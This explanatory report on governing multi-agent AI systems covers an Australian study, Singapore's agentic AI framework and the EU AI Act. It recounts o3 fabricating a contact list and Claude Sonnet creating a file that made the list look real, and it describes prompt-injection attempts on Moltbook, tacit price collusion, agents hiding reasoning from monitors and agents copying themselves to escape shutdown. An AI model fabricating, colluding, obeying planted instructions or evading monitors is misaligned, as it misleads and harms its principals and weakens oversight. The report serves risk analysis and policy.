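In 2025, Reid and colleagues sorted multi-agent systems by architecture. In one type, an orchestrator agent divides a task among specialist agents and assembles their results. In a "swarm", agents discuss a shared problem without a leader. In a "task force", agents with permanent jobs in different departments coordinate when they need to. Knowing the type helps a company predict what will go wrong. For instance, an orchestrator's bad plan affects every specialist, and agents from different departments are more likely to have conflicting targets.

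An architecture diagram doesn't show who can fix the problem, though. A purchasing agent and a warehouse agent may exchange the same messages whether they belong to one company or two, but a single manager can read both logs and correct a misunderstanding only if both agents belong to the same company.

The 2026 study therefore sorts systems into governance tiers. A tier is the least common governance that all the interacting agents can be assumed to share:

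- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under rules they have all accepted.
- In open environments, agents meet without any common authority.

Each tier keeps the risks of the previous one and adds new ones. A company can move to another tier without changing its software, for example when a customer sends an AI agent to a service desk built for people. Two divisions of one company may belong in the federated tier if neither has authority over the other's agents.

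The tiers help identify who can act, but they are a poor guide to how likely a failure is. Every team in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment would fall under singular governance, yet the results depended heavily on whether a team had a safety lead. A company would benefit from using the 2025 classification alongside the tiers.

### Singular governance

In this tier, one organisation runs all the agents and can apply every control itself. Typical systems include coding agents on a private codebase and help-desk agents for employees. Reid and colleagues list ten risk factors for this tier. Three come from how agents exchange work. They pass free text to one another, the record of what happened is scattered among them, and often nobody compares the final result with the original task. Four come from the models. Agents may share a base model, tend to agree with one another, interpret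 instructions in ways their principal didn't intend, and have been trained only for conversations with one user at a time. The remaining three are delegation between agents, work that outpaces human review, and behaviour that appears only when agents interact.

Free-text messages between agents cause trouble even in simple jobs. In one example, a contractor asks a company's assistant to arrange a trip to Sydney. The assistant sends the booking agent a free-text request that doesn't mention the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong city. If the assistant had to fill in a form, the booking agent would find the airport field empty and ask. Reid and colleagues call using such a form a structured handoff and rate it among the most effective controls for this tier. They cite research in which about a third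 of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents.

A form wouldn't have prevented the factory's mistake, because 105,000 is a valid number of units. The company would have needed a plausibility check, such as a limit on how far a forecast can differ from last quarter's sales. Such a check is most useful near the start. In an experiment by Barrak, one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised it. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

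Companies can also use different models for different agents so that the agents share fewer blind spots, but this helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

An agent that works for several people may also reveal one person's data to another. Mireshghallah and colleagues found in 2024 that models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries, even when explicitly told to protect it. Newer models may do better, but withholding the data from the agent is still a stronger safeguard than an instruction. The company can have the agent work with placeholders, such as "customer ID", and have ordinary software insert the real values only for recipients allowed to see them.

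### The contact list that never existed

The study's best example of a spreading error occurred in AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. Agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system, and each has its own computer, email account and lasting memory.

In mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet saved an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" where the other agents could see it, instead of replying that no such list existed. Agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real.

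The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. Each agent had spent more than eight hours searching when a person stepped in to stop them.

Once the file existed, the false belief could spread without any messages. It also kept returning from the file and the agents' memories after people had corrected it. The most promising control is therefore to label each shared file with its creator and the evidence it was based on, so other agents can tell a file that Claude Sonnet made from one that it found. A monitor could also have alerted a person to a new file that had no source.

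The government's summary of the study by Reid and colleagues lists a more diverse set of models among the suggested remedies for this failure. But the Village already had models from different companies, as the full study acknowledges, and the error spread anyway. The Village's operators eventually banned o3 after it had made up information for months. A ban works only on the operator's own platform and comes after the agent has done the damage.

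### Permissions, reviewers and other open problems

A company can lose track of agents it fully controls. An agent that isn't allowed to make payments may send a payment request to one that is, and the second agent may comply because models seldom check whether a request has proper authority. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy". The company can prevent it by checking authority again at every sensitive step. An agent that has started several helpers may also leave them running after it stops, unless the shutdown command reaches them or they have a time limit.

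Human reviewers are another weak point, because people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them carefully. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, slowing the agents down when requests exceed it, and planting known errors among the requests to test whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch only six of twenty planted errors, the company learns that its review process is unreliable, which a count of completed approvals would not show.

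An organisation can't solve some problems even if it runs every agent. Nobody has a good method for testing a whole system, since the number of possible situations multiplies with each agent and two runs from the same starting point can end differently. Traditional risk assessment requires a list of everything a system might do, and no one can write that list for a general-purpose agent. As a result, many projects never get past the experimental stage. Assessors could instead approve an agent's plans one by one or extend its duties gradually, as they would for an apprentice, although they can't hold the agent responsible in the same way.

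Information about failures is also scarce. Public databases mostly contain incidents that have already caused visible harm, while companies keep quiet about smaller failures they discover internally. In November 2026, the Australian government announced plans to require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). A rule limited to hacks wouldn't cover a team of agents that wastes four days on a list that doesn't exist, although other companies could learn a lot from that failure.

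### Federated governance

The shared rules of the federated tier consist of an agreement that specifies what each organisation must do and common infrastructure, such as message formats and logs, that helps enforce it. The organisations can write the agreement together, or a marketplace can impose it as a condition of entry. The organisations' interests may align, as when banks look for fraud together, or conflict, as when a buyer negotiates with a supplier.

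The new risk factors arise because the agents act for several principals. The agents may have partly conflicting interests and unequal information, and may use the same words to mean different things. Organisations can't inspect one another's systems or undo a commitment alone. Agents can also affect one another indirectly through a market or other shared environment, react to the same signal at the same moment, or connect to channels that nobody approved in advance. Over time, competition favours whatever strategy extracts the most value, whether or not the principals would approve.

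The table shows how Reid and colleagues divide some of the controls.

| Failure | What each organisation can do | What the agreement or the operator can add |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions spread from agent to agent | Filter or rephrase incoming text, and limit what its agents may do | Restrict agents to monitored channels, trace where data came from, and test for attacks jointly |
| An agent bargains dishonestly | Require a person's approval for large deals | Set rules of conduct, cancellation periods and a record of past behaviour |
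| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Little, because others take what it leaves | Impose quotas or prices, and slow everyone down when use gets too high |
| An outsider lures an agent out of the shared environment | Let the agent connect only to approved services | No further control listed |
| Many agents react at once and unsettle a market | No control listed | Delay transactions, and pause trading when too many agents move together |
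| Nobody can trace an action across companies | Log and sign its own agents' actions | Provide shared identifiers and a log that nobody can secretly alter |

There is good evidence that attackers attempt the first of these. Riegler and Gautam found 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents in 72 hours on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. A hidden instruction might tell any agent reading a post to follow an account or run a command with the agent's own login details. Each organisation would see only a small oddity in its own logs, so none would be well placed to recognise a spreading attack.

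The unsettled market is more speculative. Suppose many households let agents choose their energy supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly and thousands of agents switch to it at once. The supplier can't meet the demand and raises its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, which does the same. Each household's agent makes a sensible choice, and no supplier can stop the cycle alone.

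Even when organisations agree on rules, their agents may come from vendors with incompatible standards, which limits the infrastructure they can share. There is also no established place to test competing companies' agents together over long periods. If a company tests its purchasing agent against its own simulation of a supplier's agent, it will learn little about how the real one behaves, because it has to guess the real agent's goals and negotiating strategy.

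### Two sellers that never exchange a message

Algorithmic collusion is an unusual failure because the companies running the agents gain from it at their customers' expense. Agents can collude explicitly by discussing prices, or covertly by hiding signals in ordinary text or in the size and timing of their bids. They can also collude tacitly by watching each other's prices.

Tacit collusion might develop between two companies that sell the same goods in an online marketplace whose rules forbid collusion. Each company tells its pricing agent to maximise profit. One agent raises a price by $1, and the other does the same. After many such adjustments, each agent has observed that its rival matches price cuts, so cuts only shrink both margins, and that the rival often matches increases too. Both agents therefore keep raising prices, to well above the competitive level. Neither company asked its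 agent to collude, and a search of their messages would find no evidence of an agreement.

Researchers have produced collusion between language-model agents in simulations. Reid and colleagues' evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations, which used much simpler software. They report that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations, while Hammond and colleagues report a 28% rise in markets with two.

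A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers that don't come from the study, helps explain why high prices can last. At the high price, the two sellers earn 50 each per period. A seller who undercuts the other earns the whole 100 once, but then the price collapses and it earns nothing. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures what a unit of profit in the next period is worth now.

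- Keeping the price high is worth 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + …, which equals 50 / (1 − δ).
- Undercutting is worth 100.
- Keeping the price high therefore pays if 50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

Software that changes prices often will easily meet this condition. If a company values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today, and its agent resets prices every hour, its hourly discount factor is about 0.99999. The factor would be lower if the rival might leave the market soon, but it would fall below one half only in a very unstable market.

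The next table shows what different controls do to these numbers, assuming a discount factor of 0.9.

| Control | Which number changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban free-text messages between sellers | None, since each agent still sees the other's prices | The high price still pays |
| Monitor prices and permanently suspend colluding sellers | With a chance q of detection per period, δ becomes 0.9 × (1 − q) | The high price stops paying only if q exceeds about 44% |
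| Monitor prices and fine colluding sellers | The 50 per period shrinks by the average fine | The high price stops paying if the average fine exceeds 40 per period, for example a fine above 800 with a 5% chance of detection |
| Delay a rival's response to a price cut | The undercutter earns 100 for several periods | Undercutting pays if the delay lets it do so for at least seven periods |

Reid and colleagues propose message bans and suspension as controls for collusion. The calculation suggests that a message ban works only against explicit collusion, and that suspension needs surprisingly good detection to deter a patient seller. They don't propose fines for collusion, but fines could make up for weaker detection. They propose transaction delays for unstable markets. Against collusion, delays could backfire if the marketplace published each price cut before it took effect, because the rival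 could then match the cut immediately and the undercutter would gain nothing.

Detection is difficult because honest sellers' prices also rise together, for example when the wholesale price goes up. Agents' written reasoning could help tell the cases apart. In the study's scenario, monitoring reveals reasoning about the rival's reactions, and the sellers must inform the marketplace and withdraw their agents. The rules have to require this because a seller has no financial reason to report an agent that makes it money. Developers must also avoid training agents against the monitor, which could teach them to hide the reasoning.

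The calculation explains why sellers would stay at a high price, but not how they reach it. Two agents could start by undercutting each other and never discover that matching pays better. The simulations are evidence that some agents do discover this, but they don't show how often it would happen in a marketplace with many sellers and changing costs.

### Open environments

Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterpart on the open internet as a possible attacker, however cooperative it seems. Some experiments support this caution. In a version of the party game Werewolf, where players try to identify a hidden deceiver, agents playing the deceiver won 70% of games. In another experiment, adding one persuasive but hostile agent to a group debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

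An organisation can respond by restricting its agent to a few harmless actions, such as answering questions from a product catalogue, or by deploying a capable agent that follows voluntary standards and looks for other agents that do the same. The first option is safer and needs nobody else's cooperation, but it makes the agent much less useful. The study's term for the second is "polycentric governance", because several independent authorities supply the rules.

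Six new risk factors apply here:

- Nobody can establish in advance what an unfamiliar agent wants or can do.
- Agents stay active for long periods and accumulate money, information or influence.
- Agents' actions change the registries and marketplaces they use.
- Informal habits become hard to change once many agents follow them.
- Agents can attack the systems meant to verify them.
- No authority can require identifiers or order a shutdown.

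Agents are already changing their environment. Research at the UK's AI Security Institute found that, among tools agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If somebody tampers with one popular tool, it can pass harmful instructions to agents at dozens of companies that have no dealings with one another. Publishers can sign their releases so agents can check where a tool came from, and the registry's operator can withdraw a bad one. But a company using the tool can only treat its output as untrusted.

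Other failures in this tier are further from current experience. A group of agents might copy themselves and keep running after their owners think they have been shut down. Agents might also develop shorthand that people can't read, or use early success to buy computing power that makes them more successful. The paper presents much of this part as an exploration of what could happen, not a forecast. The available controls are weak because a company can cap the spending and number of its own agents, but not those of anyone else.

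### One agent posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one participant pretends to be many. For example, an agent that wants other companies to trust it registers four identities, A, B, C and D, in a public reputation system, then uses A, B and C to report good experiences with D. When another company's agent checks D's record, it finds several satisfied customers, all of them really the same agent as D, and goes ahead with a deal. Even if a real customer has left a warning, the false reviews outnumber it.

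The reputation system fails because it counts identities instead of independent customers. If D cheats two real customers and invents 98 happy ones, its approval rating is 98%. If the system could detect that the 98 reviews came from identities with the same principal as D, it would exclude them and the rating would fall to zero.

This is why Reid and colleagues want identity systems to tie every agent to a verified principal. They also suggest limiting each person to one basic credential and looking for groups of accounts that behave alike. These measures are the job of whoever runs the identity and reputation systems. A company deciding whether to trust D can't carry them out itself.

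Verified identities wouldn't stop every version of the attack. A dishonest company could pay real people to lend their credentials, just as some online sellers pay for false reviews. An attacker could also take over other companies' agents and make them endorse D. Each endorsement would then come from a different, verified principal, and the attack might be detectable only from the pattern of behaviour.

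Security researchers traced Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents each, which hints at how many identities one person can create. Having many agents isn't itself an attack, since a person may have good uses for them. But a reputation system that counted one person's 88 agents as 88 independent opinions would be easy to manipulate.

False identities can also hide collusion. In the pricing illustration, four independent sellers would earn 25 each at the high price, and they would gain from keeping it high only if their discount factor were at least three quarters. If two owners secretly ran two sellers each, the marketplace would still appear to have four competitors, but each owner would earn 50 and the threshold would fall back to one half, as in a market with two sellers.

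### Infrastructure that barely exists

Most of the remedies for open environments assume systems that nobody has yet built at scale. The technical standards for proving an agent's identity are fairly mature, but no widely trusted body exists to issue the credentials. Reid and colleagues compare the gap with website security before Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates automatically and helped make encrypted connections near-universal. They think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job.

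Language models give too much weight to praise when they summarise what agents report about one another, so a useful reputation system would have to encourage complaints. According to the study, no existing system both does this and resists Sybil attacks, which use false identities.

There is also no emergency stop. A stock exchange can halt its own trading, but stopping a failure that spreads through several registries and marketplaces would require their operators to act together. They have no forum to agree on this, and it isn't clear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted everyone's business to contain a suspected failure. No one can see the whole population of agents either, which they would need to do to know when a stop was necessary.

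Payments are somewhat further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf. This shows that private companies will build infrastructure when they can earn money from it, but it is harder to see who would profit from a shared emergency stop.

### Trade-offs and limits

Some controls reduce the benefits of using several agents. People can supervise agents more easily if the agents write in plain language, but agents may work faster in a compressed form that people can't read. Training for performance can push models toward this form, and Reid and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which discusses the model's tendency to produce illegible reasoning. Protecting privacy can also make agents less effective. An agent may reveal a medical appointment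 if it explains why its principal can't meet on Tuesday. Withholding the reason makes it harder to agree on a time, and a pattern of refusals can still reveal private information.

The study doesn't rank the failures by likelihood or estimate what the controls would cost. The authors consulted a small group of people from industry, and much of their evidence on dealings between companies' agents comes from simulations or older software. These limits are hard to avoid while such dealings are still rare, but they make the study more useful as a checklist than as a guide to priorities. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) gives companies shorter advice for each tier. It recommends that they test their own agents together, agree on safeguards and escalation points with partners before connecting agents, and assume that anonymous counterparts may attack.

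The paper identifies gaps for policymakers but does not recommend how to fill them. It leaves open whether a regulator, a standards body or a new law should supply the missing identity system or emergency stop. It comes close to recommending early action when it warns that such infrastructure will be cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on something else. The warning is plausible, but acting early also risks choosing the wrong standard before anyone knows how companies will use agents.

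The study also assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in any interaction, so it doesn't analyse interactions between two consumers' agents, such as negotiating the price of a second-hand car. Neither owner is likely to have a risk team, keep useful logs or know which controls to apply. Consumers can also adopt highly autonomous agents without the approval process that slows companies down, so they may be among the first to let their agents deal freely with strangers, despite having the fewest safeguards.

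## Singapore's model framework for agentic AI

The Australian study describes controls but does not address policy. Singapore's government has gone further by publishing voluntary advice for companies that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's media and technology regulator, wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI for companies that build their own agents and those that buy them. IMDA uses "agentic AI" for systems of one or more agents, so the term is broader than the OECD's and covers the buying company's single purchasing agent.

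### Versions 1.0 and 1.5

Josephine Teo, who heads the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), launched the first version of the framework in Davos. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies on deploying agentic AI responsibly. IMDA then revised the framework using feedback from more than 60 companies.

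| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22 January 2026 | First release, in four parts: limiting risk in advance, human accountability, technical controls, and users' responsibilities |
| 1.5 | 20 May 2026 | A section on multi-agent risks; system complexity and outside vendors' agents as risk factors; ways to check that human approval still works; advice on choosing controls and managing changes; case studies |
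| 1.5, updated | 5 June 2026 | A case study from the drug company MSD |

The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the June text. IMDA's May text is also numbered 1.5, so a reference to "version 1.5" could mean either.

The new section on multi-agent risks draws on the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues and uses the same three categories as Hammond and colleagues: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. To illustrate conflict, IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks them. IMDA also warns of "agent sprawl", where a company creates agents faster than it can track them. Like Reid and colleagues, it warns that testing each agent alone can't reveal everything a group might do, but it leaves open how far these risks differ in kind from those of a single agent.

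### Limits on access and identity

In the first part of the framework, IMDA asks companies to judge a proposed use by how much harm an error could do and how likely an error is. The harm depends partly on whether the agent can change data or only read it, and on whether anyone can reverse its actions. IMDA notes that an action may be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as a contract. By this test, accepting an offer for servers is much riskier than asking for a quote, even though the agent only sends a message in both cases.

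IMDA treats a system of interacting agents as more likely to go wrong than a single agent following fixed steps. Yet its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is to use several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent. Both points can be right, because splitting the work limits what an attacker can do with one hijacked agent but creates handovers where information can get lost. A company that follows the OpenClaw advice may therefore also need something like the safety lead that Srinivasan and colleagues tested.

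Each agent should have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, and the company should link it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A central register of these identities would help prevent agent sprawl. The agent should have only the permissions it needs, for a limited time, and should not be able to pass them on. Employees should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems make this difficult. Most are designed for a single user with fixed permissions, but an agent may act for several people or create further agents.

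Time limits on the purchasing agent's authority could have reduced the overspending in the server purchase. If that authority had expired every hour, and renewing it had required reading the current spending limit, the agent could have acted on the old $20,000 limit for at most an hour after the change.

One of IMDA's case studies comes close to this. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed authorisation that includes a maximum total payment. Secure hardware then checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. This is safer than checking once, but the hardware uses only the maximum in the authorisation. If somebody lowered the limit in another system during a run, the old maximum would presumably apply until the director issued a new authorisation.

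### Approval at significant checkpoints

IMDA wants people to remain accountable for what agents do and suggests how a company might divide responsibilities among its leaders, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users. At the accounting firm PwC in Singapore, for example, a "use case owner" is accountable for the responsible use of a system in which three agents draft reports. Other staff assess the risks, maintain the agents and approve the drafts.

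But accountable people can't watch everything agents do. Suppose a company's purchasing agents handle 200 negotiations a day, with 50 steps in each. If employees spent 30 seconds approving each step, they would need about 83 hours a day. If they spent three minutes approving only the final commitment in each negotiation, they would need ten hours, and each commitment would get six times as much attention as each step would have.

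IMDA therefore recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", and describes four kinds of action that should trigger one:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
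- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a chosen amount

A request for human approval should be short and explain the risk, since few people will read a long log. For complicated tasks, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the agent's plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Automated monitoring covers the steps between checkpoints. If the system can't reach a human approver, it should refuse the action by default.

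IMDA's May revision added ways to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, such as tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Both numbers are hard to interpret. If 2% of an agent's requests contain a mistake, a careful reviewer will reject about 2%, and their record will look much like that of someone who approves requests without checking them. Planting known errors among the requests, as Reid and colleagues suggest, would be a better test of reviewers' attention.

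Even when agents need approval for only some actions, reviewing their requests can become a burden. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, found it useful to let its developers run coding agents in sandboxes, where the agents can carry out some commands without asking. Fewer commands need approval because the sandbox limits the damage an unapproved one could do.

### Controls, joint tests and users

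For technical controls, IMDA prefers restrictions built into the system over written instructions to the agent. A company that doesn't want an agent to use a tool should block access to it, because the agent may ignore or forget an instruction. The framework's two sample controls for interactions between agents are to have them exchange structured messages instead of free text and to limit the memory they share. Limiting shared memory might have helped in AI Village, where several agents believed a contact list existed because of an empty shared file.

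IMDA also advises companies to test agents individually and together. Joint tests should check for competitive behaviour and show what happens to the other agents when an attacker takes over one. Because agents behave differently from run to run, companies should repeat the tests many times. They should then release agents gradually and keep monitoring them, since miscoordination may appear only over time and in realistic conditions. Even a small change to one agent can affect the others, so companies should decide in advance which changes require a new review.

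In October 2026, IMDA followed this with a starter kit for testing agents. The kit covers the tools agents use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *No single safeguard is sufficient*).

The last part of the framework concerns users. Companies should tell people that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and which person to contact if it malfunctions. Employees who work with agents need training in how agents fail, and enough practice to do critical work themselves if the agents stop working. This part has no specific advice on multi-agent systems, and it assumes that the user is a person. A customer who sends an agent instead may never see a notice on the screen.

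### When the other agent belongs to someone else

The framework works best when one company runs all the agents, the first of the Australian study's three tiers. In the server purchase, a checkpoint before the final commitment could have caught the overspending but probably not the misread delivery date.

IMDA's list of irreversible actions also suits negotiations poorly because it includes sending communications, which make up much of a negotiation. If 20 of the 50 steps in each negotiation were messages to a supplier's agent, the company with 200 negotiations would have 4,000 messages to approve every day and would have to exempt most of them.

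Checkpoints at both companies don't fully solve the problem either. Suppose the buyer's employee approves a price of $9,800 in the morning, the buyer's limit then drops to $9,000, and the supplier's employee confirms the sale in the afternoon. Both people followed their procedures, but the deal exceeds the limit. The buyer could shorten the gap by making its offer expire after an hour. Only the marketplace could require both sides to confirm at the same time.

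IMDA recognises that companies often can't see inside agents from outside vendors. It tells them to put security and data protection in contracts, ask vendors what their agents can do, and require features such as access logs. This is sensible advice for a company buying an agent, but the company buying servers has no contract for the supplier's agent. The two companies' agents are still negotiating the contract for the servers, so terms covering the supplier's agent would have to come from an earlier agreement between the companies or from the marketplace's rules.

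If a company can't get enough transparency, IMDA suggests using a different product or restricting what the agent does. MSD restricts agents built into outside vendors' software. By default, it keeps them within that software, because nobody has exhaustively tested what they do across platforms. This avoids many multi-agent failures, but it would also rule out the server purchase.

Tacit collusion between pricing agents, which IMDA lists as a multi-agent risk, is even harder to catch. An agent that raises a price by $1 does nothing unusual, irreversible or obviously high-stakes, so it might never trigger a checkpoint.

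The framework's best evidence about dealing with someone else's AI comes from tests by Google and Singapore's government. They had an agent operate a computer to test the safety of chatbots, including one set up to reply with malicious instructions. The agent sometimes followed those instructions and opened arbitrary web addresses. A list of approved websites could prevent that, but a purchasing agent would still have to read its counterpart's messages, which could contain other malicious instructions.

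Singapore is working on ways for agents from different organisations to identify one another. In November 2026, member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where others could check an agent's identity and authority, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). The government supports the aim but hasn't decided whether a registry is necessary. Meanwhile, IMDA and several technology companies are exploring whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing checks on an agent's authority before a financial transaction.

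### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore also brings together researchers to discuss problems that companies can't yet solve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) sets out a research agenda that grew out of a meeting in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including researchers from China's Tsinghua University, Alibaba and Huawei, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They took part as individuals, so the agenda doesn't commit their employers or governments.

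A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is "multi-agent stability", a system's ability to withstand failures caused by interactions between its agents. Developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and study how errors spread and accumulate. Companies that deploy agents should test them together even if each has passed its own safety tests. Bengio and colleagues also want tests across separate systems that share models, tools or infrastructure. They call this a shared responsibility but don't name anyone to organise it.

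Many of the technical measures they describe apply within one company's system. Anthropic, for example, limits how many agents can run in a session and how far they can delegate work. For agents that cross organisational boundaries, the companion report assigns coherent oversight to whoever operates the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates the agents, but the server purchase has no such layer.

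The contributors want researchers to work on several problems that bear on multi-agent systems:

- adversarial testing of several agents working together
- monitoring groups of deployed agents to detect and stop coordinated misuse
- infrastructure for identifying agents and tracing their actions
- pricing agents' failures and deciding who is responsible, so that insurance and liability can encourage care
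- how people's supervision of agents changes in everyday use

The last topic matters for checkpoints because people who see many approval requests start to accept them without looking, according to warnings from Anthropic and Perplexity cited in the companion report. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. This suggests that some people supervise by interrupting instead of approving each action, though it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

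Bengio and colleagues describe multi-agent governance as "a pressing challenge" and multi-agent stability as one of the most recently developed principles. They see regulators and standards bodies in the United States, China and Singapore increasingly agreeing that interactions between agents are a source of risk. This agreement is useful, but it mostly concerns what could go wrong, and their policies differ. China's internet regulator has already called for a central platform for registering agents, while Singapore is still considering one.

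The companion report often cites IMDA's framework, but IMDA staff helped coordinate the writing of the report, so these citations aren't independent support. The report also describes the framework as "mandating" checks after deployment, although the framework is voluntary.

### Evidence of use and pressure for binding rules

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, treats the new case studies as evidence that organisations have put the framework into practice, including for multi-agent systems. Version 1.5 has 15 case studies, which show that companies can carry out many of the recommendations. For example, Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how feasible human review is. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval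 for 30%, and does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

However, the case studies can't show how widely companies use the framework or whether it prevents failures. IMDA invited examples of responsible deployment, so companies had little reason to submit their failures, and many of the practices may predate the framework. One example seems to conflict with the framework's advice. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 agents with access to as much company information as possible, while IMDA recommends giving each agent the minimum it needs. The company is more careful with its one public-facing agent, and employees check incoming messages before they reach it.

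In parliament, critics have focused on the lack of enforcement. In May 2026, Sylvia Lim asked what would cause the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) restated the advice on checkpoints and promised to keep monitoring how companies use agents, but did not name a trigger. In August, Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care companies must meet when their agents act without human review. MDDI (2026) referred him to the framework and, on whether rules might be tightened, to an earlier reply.

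Singapore has reasonable grounds to wait before legislating. Teo said in July that the risks of agentic AI are "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*, 2026), and IMDA can revise guidance much faster than parliament can amend a law. But a voluntary framework depends on companies choosing to follow it, and a careful company can still suffer if its trading partner ignores the advice. By October, the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026).

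## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Unlike Singapore's voluntary framework, the EU's AI Act is binding, and regulators have been able to enforce parts of it since August 2026. The Act affects AI agents through its duties on companies that provide or use AI systems for "high-risk" purposes, such as sorting job applications, and on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, on which many agents run. Both sets of duties deal with one system or one model at a time, but a code of practice for the model developers mentions collusion and conflict between AI systems.

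### High-risk uses and the most advanced models

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on systems whose uses could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. These uses include hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring, remote biometric identification, and safety components of infrastructure and products. The Act places few or no duties on most other systems.

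An agent's risk level therefore depends on what it is for, not on how freely it acts or how many other agents it deals with. A simple program that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, while an agent that spends €1 million a year on office furniture without supervision would not. *Mind The Gap* points out that the Act doesn't define agentic AI and treats agents as ordinary AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council (2026), which amended the Act in July, uses the term in a list of codes for the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems. A body can now apply to certify systems based on "emerging AI technologies", a category that includes "Agentic AI", but the list doesn't specify whether that means one agent or several.

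The second route covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models. But in their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years.

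The Act requires these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the signatories. Following the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act, whereas following a harmonised standard would create a presumption of compliance.

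### Duties in force in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems a few days before the first of them were due to apply. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

| Duty | Applies from | Relevance to interacting agents |
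|---|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Covers any agent that does these things, alone or with others |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Covers the models that agents run on |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Protects people, not other agents |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent | 2 December 2026 | No special relevance |
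| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Not yet in force |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | Not yet in force |

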